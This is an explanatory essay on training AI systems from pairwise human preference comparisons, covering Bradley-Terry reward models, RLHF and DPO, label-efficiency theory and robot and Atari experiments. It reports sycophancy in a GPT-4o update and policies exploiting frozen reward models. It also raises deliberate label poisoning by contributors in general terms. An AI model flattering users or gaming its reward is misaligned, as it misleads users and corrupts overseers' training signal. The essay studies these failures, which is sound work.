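# Learning from few human preference comparisons, and the risk of steering a system with few labels

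## How a system learns from pairwise comparisons

Learning from human preferences is a way of training an AI system by showing people two samples of its behaviour and asking which is better. Their answers replace a written rule that defines success. Developers use this method when they can recognise good behaviour but can't define it, as with much of what people want from a robot and nearly everything they want from a chatbot. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and video games, and later applied it to language models, which write text in reply to a prompt.

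In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. In one task, both clips showed a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, that meant the clip where the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if both moved about equally far, the one where the centre was higher. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

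With a language model, the two samples are answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Someone asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The data record that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been accuracy, caution or length.

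A query is a pair of samples sent to a person. The person's judgement is a comparison, and the recorded answer is a label. The policy is the system being trained. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. A reward model is a separate model, fitted to the labels, that scores any sample of behaviour.

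### Why people compare

A policy can also learn by imitating human demonstrations, but people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's, which are hard for people to control well enough to demonstrate a task. For text, ideal answers are expensive to write, as Liu and colleagues point out, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example.

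People could instead score the system's behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward, needs such scores, but sometimes for hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone can review. People can score a small part of the behaviour, but they have to keep a steady standard, so that a 4 out of 5 means the same in the afternoon as it did in the morning. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that picking the better of two dialogues does not require remembering such a standard. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

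Comparisons are easy to collect, but they don't necessarily record what a person wants more faithfully than scores do. In the robot experiments of *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found comparisons slightly but consistently easier than marking a preference on a scale, but the scale gave better results overall. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once side by side, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities in the two settings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models acting as judges, found that putting two answers side by side magnified small differences in tone and style. People comparing answers may also give such differences too much weight.

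A vote, unlike a comparison, is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods for training on votes, KTO and BCO, which don't need two answers to the same prompt. A comparison becomes two votes if the winner counts as a thumbs-up and the loser as a thumbs-down. *KTO* (2024) does roughly this but acknowledges that the step is naive, since the loser of a close comparison may still be a good answer. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), votes can cost less and be easier to give, but comparisons are far better for ranking the strongest candidates.

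OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to shape its models. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update added such data as another reward signal. The company later judged that this and several other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and thought they may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree (quoted in Willison, 2025).

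### From choices to scores

A label records a choice, and a reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every sample has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

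Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference in their ratings. Only differences matter. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

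For a robot clip, r is the sum of the rewards at each moment. The fitted model can therefore give a reward for a single moment, even though people judged only whole clips.

The assumption simplifies in at least two ways. First, it gives everybody the same hidden scores, but people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. By the formula, two people answering independently would agree on 61% of pairs with a gap of 1 and on 91% of pairs with a gap of 3. Second, the assumption treats mistakes as extremely rare once the gap is large, but people also press the wrong button on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random,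 which lowers the 95% to 91%.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. Writing σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), it is

loss = − average over labels of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. A label choosing A adds 0.31 to the total loss before averaging, and a label choosing B adds 1.31. With a gap of 3 points, the figures are 0.05 and 3.05. Training therefore corrects confident wrong predictions most strongly. A tie counts as half a choice for each option and pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues discarded the queries that a contractor could not judge.

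A label affects more than the two samples in the query because one network produces all the scores. For language models, developers typically replace the final layer of a pretrained model with one that outputs a single number. The simplest version keeps the rest of the network fixed, so fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' internal representations. A label on one pair also shifts the scores of every other answer that the network represents in a similar way, which is how a few labels can govern behaviour that nobody has labelled, for better or worse.

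### Two routes from labels to behaviour

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Later work has largely followed the version by Ouyang and colleagues. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. In the last step, which used no human labelling, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more likely.

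The policy does not simply chase the score. Its objective is

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started from. The second term penalizes moving away from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer becomes ten times more likely than it was under π₀, its penalty is 2.3β. The reward model learned from answers that π₀ or a similar policy wrote, so its scores are reliable only for answers like those. Without the penalty, the policy will find answers that score well but that people dislike, which is known as overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

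Developers can alternate the last two steps by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. This is called online collection. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons came from earlier models trained to imitate the contractors.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same penalised objective, whose best solution is known. The ideal policy takes the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that for r gives

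r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, so it is very costly even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is in both scores and cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

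loss = − average over labels of log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) )

The log-ratio measures how much more likely the policy has become to write an answer than it was before training. Multiplied by β, it gives the answer an implicit score, which replaces the reward model's score. When training begins, both ratios are 1, so both implicit scores are 0 and the predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit scores still rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

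Training on a label can greatly shift the odds between two answers while changing the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) only slightly. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 means that the odds have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for two answers of 100 tokens each, that shift can come from making every token of the chosen answer 5% more likely and every token of the rejected answer 5% less likely.

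RLHF and DPO make the same assumption about how people choose and, in theory, lead to the same policy. In practice, RLHF keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, while DPO in its basic form learns only from pairs already in the data. Liu and colleagues think that an explicit reward model can work better when labels are scarce, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to express the preferences directly.

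### Counting labels, and who supplies them

In this literature, "sample efficiency" can refer to how many human labels a method needs or to how much the policy has to act in its environment, for example by playing a game, moving a robot or writing answers. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the two separately and proves that, for its algorithm, the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the reward is and not on how the environment behaves. *UBP2* (2026) also treats them as separate difficulties, because trying things out can be impractical where mistakes are dangerous, even if people are willing to give many labels. Here we are concerned with label efficiency, meaning how good the behaviour becomes for a given number of labels.

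Whoever supplies the labels influences what the system becomes, and someone could use that influence to steer it from two positions. The first is control of the whole label set. Developers normally have this control, and so does anyone who takes a freely downloadable model and trains it further on their own labels. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions for their model and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the model is aligned to their own preferences as well as to those of the contractors who supplied the labels.

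The second position belongs to a person who contributes some of the labels while others, presumably honest, contribute the rest. This person could be a single contractor or a user whose votes go into training. Bad labels from this position are a case of poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. How far the other labels offset them depends on how the data is collected. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT each had a label from only one contractor because of cost, so there was usually no second opinion to contradict a bad label. But the researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer account, which limited how far one customer could shape the questions, if not the answers.

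As label efficiency improves, each label has more influence on what the system learns, and the loss does not depend on the motives of the person who gave the label. How few labels are enough to teach a system what people want? Could a similarly small number turn it towards harm, whether someone controls all of the labels or only a few?

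## How much one comparison can tell

A comparison has two possible answers, so a label carries at most one bit of information. One bit can halve the number of remaining possibilities. Ten bits can identify one possibility among 1,024, and fewer than ten yes-or-no answers can't do that reliably.

A label carries less than one bit if people make mistakes. For a person who gives the wrong answer with probability e, the most that a label can carry is 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the entropy:

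H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If 10% of answers are wrong, a label carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so a task that needs 10 bits takes at least 19 labels. If 30% are wrong, the maximum is 0.12 bits per label. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they disagreed only because of independent mistakes at a constant rate, each was wrong about 16% of the time and each label carried at most 0.36 bits.

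Predictable answers also give little information. If developers can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, it gives them at most 0.29 bits, even from a person who never errs. Similarly, many of the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine answers follow from others: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Together, the 36 comparisons give at most 18.5 bits. Ouyang and colleagues split their rankings into separate pairs anyway. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this still leads to the right scores given enough data, but that fitting each ranking as a whole makes better use of the same data.

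### From thousands of questions to ten

The number of bits a task needs depends on the number of possibilities. For example, 1,000 unrelated items can be ranked in 1000! possible orders, so finding the right one takes at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. Standard sorting methods come close to this minimum. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the minimum rises to about 16,000.

Suppose the only unknown is a single number, such as how many extra seconds of travel, between 0 and 1,000, a passenger would accept for a smoother ride. Each query offers a smoother ride that takes x seconds longer, and the answer shows whether the passenger's limit is above or below x. If x is always the midpoint of the remaining interval and the passenger never errs, about ten queries are enough to find the limit to within a second.

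Choosing x at random is far slower. A question helps only if x falls inside the interval still open, and once that interval is 10 seconds wide, only one random question in 100 helps. After m random questions, the interval is on average about 2,000/m seconds wide, so narrowing it to a second or two takes on the order of 1,000 questions.

### How structure reduces the count

Most tasks lie between these extremes. The items are related, but one number can't capture how they differ. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the example of an optician who finds a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, presumably by understanding how prescriptions relate to each other.

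Their analysis gives every item a known position in a space of d dimensions. For songs, the dimensions might be tempo and loudness. It assumes that each person has an ideal point in this space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. In two dimensions, a comparison shows which side of the line midway between two songs the ideal point is on. The lines for all the pairs divide the space into regions, each corresponding to one ranking. The number of regions grows roughly as n^(2d) for n items, far slower than n!. For 1,000 items in two dimensions, there are about 125 billion possible rankings, so identifying one takes 37 bits, compared with 8,530 if the items could be ranked in any order.

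The algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the ones it has already ranked, but skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier answers. It can soon skip nearly all of them. Once it has ranked k items, the chance that it needs to ask how the next item compares with any given one of them is at most of order d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item requires about d/k questions, and the total for n items is of order d log n.

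Random questions do much worse here too. In two dimensions, asking about a random half of the 499,500 pairs gives at most about a one-in-four chance of determining the ranking. Much of this difference comes from requiring a perfect ranking, since a random question is unlikely to be the one that separates two nearly equal items. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if someone correctly ranks m items picked at random, any full ranking that fits both those answers and the geometry gets only a fraction of order d/m² of all pairs wrong. In two dimensions, picking 50 of the 1,000 items at random and asking about all 1,225 pairs among them, in any order, would therefore give an error of the order of one pair in a thousand, up to a constant that the proof leaves open. Training a policy rarely requires a perfect ranking, so random comparisons are less wasteful than the result about exact rankings suggests.

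The d log n count rests on the strong assumptions that the items' positions are known in advance and that every answer is correct. It is also an average over the possible rankings, and some arrangements can require at least n − 1 comparisons even in two dimensions. If people err at random, asking several of them each question and taking the majority answer can correct for this, but it raises the count to about d log² n. If a person would make the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't help, and the best available result is an approximate ranking.

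Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their algorithm designed to handle repeated mistakes, using human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were to one another. With the signals placed in two dimensions, the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons on average, and its results differed from the human judgements on 31% of pairs. The two-dimensional positions, fitted to the full data, themselves differed from the human judgements on 23% of pairs, so most of the error came from the assumed structure and relatively little from using fewer labels.

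Adaptive questioning can also save almost no comparisons. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared a different adaptive ranking method with counting how often each item won. The two were almost equally accurate with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The adaptive method was harder to run in parallel because each question depended on earlier answers.

### Measuring the size of a gap

Ranking items requires knowing only which of each pair is better. A reward model also has to learn how much better, because training may trade a small gain on one prompt against a large loss on another. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap between two scores can be inferred only from how often people choose the weaker option.

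Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. When the unknown is the gap between two options' scores, each label contributes p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first option. After n labels on the same pair, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the first option | Fisher information per label | Labels for a typical error of 0.1 |
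|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

When one option nearly always wins, almost all the labels are the same, so they barely distinguish a score gap of 5 from a gap of 10. Labels on near-ties are the most informative about scores, but near-ties are also where it is hardest to tell which option is better. If the true gap is 0.1, it takes 400 labels to reduce the typical error to the size of the gap.

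The choice of which pairs to label can therefore greatly affect how many labels are needed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives an example with d pairs of options, where the gap between the options is 1 in every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. The task is to find the better option in every pair. Reducing uncertainty evenly across the pairs takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while leaving each pair alone once its answer is clear takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving is this large because only one pair is difficult. If all 100 gaps were 0.1, each pair would need many labels under either approach.

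In practice, developers usually collect only one label or a few on each pair, and the pairs share a reward model. In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of d features, and the labels only have to determine the d weights. Zhu and colleagues show that the typical error in the fitted gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data, is then at most of order

(1/γ) √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest score gap that the analysis allows. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many. The number of possible answers, which is astronomical for a language model, doesn't enter the formula.

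For language models, d can still be large. Liu and colleagues list the sizes of the internal representations that reward models can use as features, from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. Setting √(d/n) to 0.1 gives about 77,000 labels for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.2 million for GPT-3, before allowing for γ. These figures are probably too high, because meaningful answers may differ in far fewer directions than the representation has dimensions, which Zhu and colleagues think is usually the case.

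### Coverage and pessimism

The √(d/n) rule describes errors on pairs like those in the data, but training can lead the policy to behave quite differently from the answers in those pairs. If the two answers in every query were equally accurate and differed only in length, no number of labels would reveal how much people care about accuracy. If the reward model gave accuracy the wrong weight, nothing in the data would correct it.

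Zhu and colleagues bound how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one. The bound is the estimation error multiplied by a coverage factor, which is small if the queries varied the features that matter to the best policy's behaviour and large if they rarely did.

They also construct a problem with just four possible actions in which the usual procedure fails. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood and choosing the action with the highest score loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many labels there are. More generally, an action with very few labels can get a high score by luck, and choosing the highest score favours lucky ones. The estimate for such an action depends on those few labels, whether honest, mistaken or deliberately false.

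Their remedy is pessimism, or judging each policy by the lowest score still compatible with the labels. Suppose one action has many labels and an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, while another has few labels and a score of 1.5, give or take 1. The usual procedure chooses the second action because its estimate is higher. The pessimistic method chooses the first because its lowest plausible score is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the second. On the four-action problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using the same kind of data can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor.

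Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical justification for RLHF's penalty on moving away from the starting policy. But pessimism only protects against bad behaviour that looks good. It can't find good behaviour that the data leave out, which requires new comparisons, so the guarantee is weak if the best policy acts in ways that no query showed.

### Are comparisons worse than rewards?

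Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that under the usual assumptions a system learning from comparisons needs no more experience of its environment than it would with true rewards, though it also needs human labels. This holds even though comparisons seem harder to learn from, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences, but not the other way round.

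The method places an interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps all the reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value and no one has to label anything. If they don't, people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference sample several times. The interface then converts the behaviour's share of wins into a score and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

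The number of human queries grows with the accuracy required of the policy. It also grows as the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities flattens, because the share of wins then changes very little with the score. It doesn't grow with the amount of experience the algorithm uses.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify unless people sometimes choose the weaker option, and do so more often when the gap in scores is small. Suppose that outcome A has a score of 1, C has a score of 0, and B is somewhere in between. People who never err prefer A to B and B to C, whether B's score is 0.1 or 0.9. The system may have to choose between an action that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal chance. The first is better if B's score is above 0.5 and the second is better if it is below, but no number of error-free comparisons between A, B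 and C would reveal which is the case. If people make more mistakes when the gap is smaller, the frequency of those mistakes shows where B lies. Mistakes therefore make a label less informative about which option is better, but they are also the only evidence of how far apart the options are when their frequency depends on the gap.

### When the range of rewards is wide

A reward model may have to score both excellent answers and terrible ones, which makes the factor γ in the error bound very small. The number of labels in the guarantee grows as 1/γ², and therefore exponentially with the range of the reward, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The value of 1/γ² is 26 for a range of 1, 490 for a range of 3, and about 485 million for a range of 10. Questions with one correct answer are a natural example of a wide range, since people should almost always prefer the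 right answer to a wrong one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this is a weakness of existing methods and not just the result of a loose proof. Some methods compare the improving policy's answers with answers from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's answer scores 0 and two new answers score 7 and 8. Both new answers beat the old one more than 99.9% of the time. It takes about 15,000 labels on each new answer for the difference between their win rates to be twice its typical error. By the same standard, comparing the two new answers directly takes about 15 labels in total.

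SE-POPO, the method Chen and colleagues propose, trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent that supplies the second answer, then makes the trained policy the opponent in the next round. Even against a weak opponent, each round raises the score by at least a constant amount. After roughly as many rounds as the range of the reward, the opponent is good enough that the remaining gaps are small and the labels are informative again. The number of labels needed for the guarantee then grows with the seventh power of the range instead of exponentially. Earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

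At a range of 10, the seventh power is 10 million, while exp(10) is only about 22,000. If the other constants were equal, the new guarantee would be better only above a range of about 22. The result matters more for showing that comparisons don't inherently require exponentially many labels than for estimating how many labels a real project needs.

In experiments, the gains were small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simplified version of SE-POPO, using a reward model instead of human labellers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method that also encourages exploration. In a separate test, they varied only the source of the second answer. After three rounds of DPO, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time if both answers in each query came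 from the current policy, and 89.4% if one came from the starting model.

### Neural networks and real people

These guarantees apply to reward models much simpler than the ones developers use. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that some weighting of them reproduces people's true scores exactly. Developers usually train the whole network on the labels, so the features change during training and there is no fixed d to put into the formula. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic algorithm may not work directly with a neural network, in which case developers would need an approximation such as the penalty in RLHF. The main proof for SE-POPO also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the method considers.

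The formulas also assume that analysts know how the score gap between two options affects how often people pick each one. Wang and colleagues show that without this knowledge, labels may fail to identify the best policy even when there are only two candidates. In practice, analysts assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which affects the gap they infer. If people pick A over B 95% of the time, the formula implies a gap of 2.9. But if one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no option can win more than 95% of the time, so the same data would fit any very large gap.

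Random answers of this sort are also worse than the mistakes in the Bradley-Terry model, because they are equally common at every gap and so carry no information about its size. If one answer in ten is random, the Fisher information from a label falls by more than half at a gap of 3 and by about nine-tenths at a gap of 5. Asking the same person again may not help, because someone who misread an answer or holds a fixed prejudice may repeat the judgement. The √(d/n) rule, however, assumes that every label is new evidence.

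People's preferences also may not correspond to any scores at all. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which showed that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce such a cycle, however many labels are collected. Wang and colleagues instead aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. If three options form a cycle and each beats the next equally strongly, this policy picks each one a third of the time. A von Neumann winner always exists, but it may have to choose at random, and using it as the goal means giving up the idea that one behaviour is best.

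## Learning robot and game behaviour from hundreds of comparisons

Researchers trained policies on comparisons before 2017, but only on small problems. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* in 2011 and a follow-up, *APRIL*, in 2012. In *APRIL*, people compared whole trajectories (complete runs of a task). According to Christiano and colleagues, the tasks were either small and discrete or had four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) used shorter segments of behaviour but also relied on hand-designed features, and a program made all the comparisons.

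Hand-made features keep the number of labels low, but they don't work for a policy that sees only the pixels of a video game. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips and took three to five seconds per query.

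### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues use RLHF with online collection, but run its three processes at the same time rather than in turn. The policy keeps training while people compare clips of its behaviour and the reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, and the system averages their scores. Each network trains on a different random sample of the labels, so their predictions tend to be similar where the labels provide enough evidence and to differ where they don't. To choose queries, the system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, then asks people to compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most.

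People give labels fastest at the beginning. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels compare clips of an untrained policy. The rate then falls, but labelling continues throughout training because an improving policy reaches situations that the early labels don't cover. On Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gives more weight to recent behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that could have revealed the goal without any labels. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let a robot's run continue after it fell over, since ending the run would have shown that falling matters.

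### What 700 and 5,500 labels achieved

Most of the test tasks had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure its success. They also used it to build a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated labels are free and instant, and they always match the task as its designers defined it.

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels, covering about 35 minutes of robot behaviour, to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. The evidence is limited, though, because they did only one run per task with human labels, and one of them supplied the labels for two of the tasks.

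Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did much better. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance proved more useful than the bonus for standing in the original reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policy did slightly better than with the true reward used to generate them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier.

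The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human labels per game, which took contractors around five hours. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. On most games, human labels worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. A policy trained on simulated labels eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the task was learnable from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Qbert may have been too confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. An untrained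 policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it gets little reward to learn from, but the contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries answered in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers labelled these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

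The 900 labels for the backflip carried at most 900 bits, about as much as 110 characters of plain text. They only had to indicate which movements were closer to a backflip. The policy learned how to move each joint to produce those movements by trial and error in the simulator.

### Clips, timing and the Pong rallies

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one part at a time, using simulated labels. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

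They also tried fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting comparisons, even though a number contains more information than a choice. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they reduced every reward to its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

Choosing queries by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks it was worse than choosing at random.

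The timing of the labels mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, policies developed bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels were all correct, since they came from the simulated labeller, but the problem was that they covered only early behaviour. An untrained player presumably misses the ball a lot and rarely wins a point, so its clips show much more about losing points than about winning them.

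Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a reward model can be unsafe to reuse even when its labels come from throughout a successful run. They froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of nine games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, a clear case of overoptimization. They found no persistent exploitation when labelling continued during training. When a policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the behaviour appears in the clips being labelled, and new labels can correct the flaw.

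### Demonstrations for behaviour that never happens by chance

A comparison can teach a policy to prefer good behaviour only if some good behaviour appears in the clips. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which points are rare, Ibarz and colleagues found that policies made no progress from labels alone. They therefore first trained the policy to imitate an expert, who played between three and nine episodes of each game, and then improved it further with labels on its own behaviour. Most of these experiments used simulated labels, between 1,133 and 6,800 per game.

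In Qbert, a policy trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations contain about 84 minutes of play, while the extra labels would have taken a person more than seven hours at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, and much of the benefit came from the first demonstration. About 1,000 labels were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

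Demonstrations can also provide labels without anyone making a comparison. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the early policy with clips of an expert and automatically recorded the expert's clip as better. From 500 ordinary queries, they got 1,000 extra labels this way. These labels helped in games where success is hard to reach by chance, but they hurt in Breakout, where the expert played poorly. In Enduro, the expert was so weak that even demonstrations without these labels hurt performance.

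### Exploring before anyone labels

Good demonstrations are hard to get for many robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) offers another way to make the first queries informative. An untrained robot moves mostly at random, so its clips look alike and are hard to judge. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without labels, in which the policy earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A state's unfamiliarity is measured by its distance from similar states the policy has already visited. By the time people start comparing clips, the robot is moving in varied and more coherent ways.

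PEBBLE's second addition lets the policy learn from old experience. Some reinforcement learning algorithms store everything the policy has done and reuse it many times, so they need much less practice. But the stored rewards go out of date each time the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that cope better with a changing reward but learn only from fresh experience. PEBBLE instead recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, which requires no new labels.

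With 1,400 simulated labels on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The paper's reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. These comparisons are fairer than comparing the two methods' scores, because PEBBLE also uses a more efficient learning algorithm. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards significantly improved PEBBLE's results, and exploration improved them further.

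### Pseudo-labels

An experiment produces far more clips than anyone will compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses these clips by letting the reward model label some of the pairs. If the reward model is confident enough about which clip is better, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label that it also trains on. The required confidence was 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, which means a score gap of at least 4.6 or 6.9 in the Bradley-Terry model.

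SURF also makes extra training examples by cutting shorter clips from the ones people have compared. It assumes people would have the same preference between the shorter clips. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail if the cut removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as a fall at the end.

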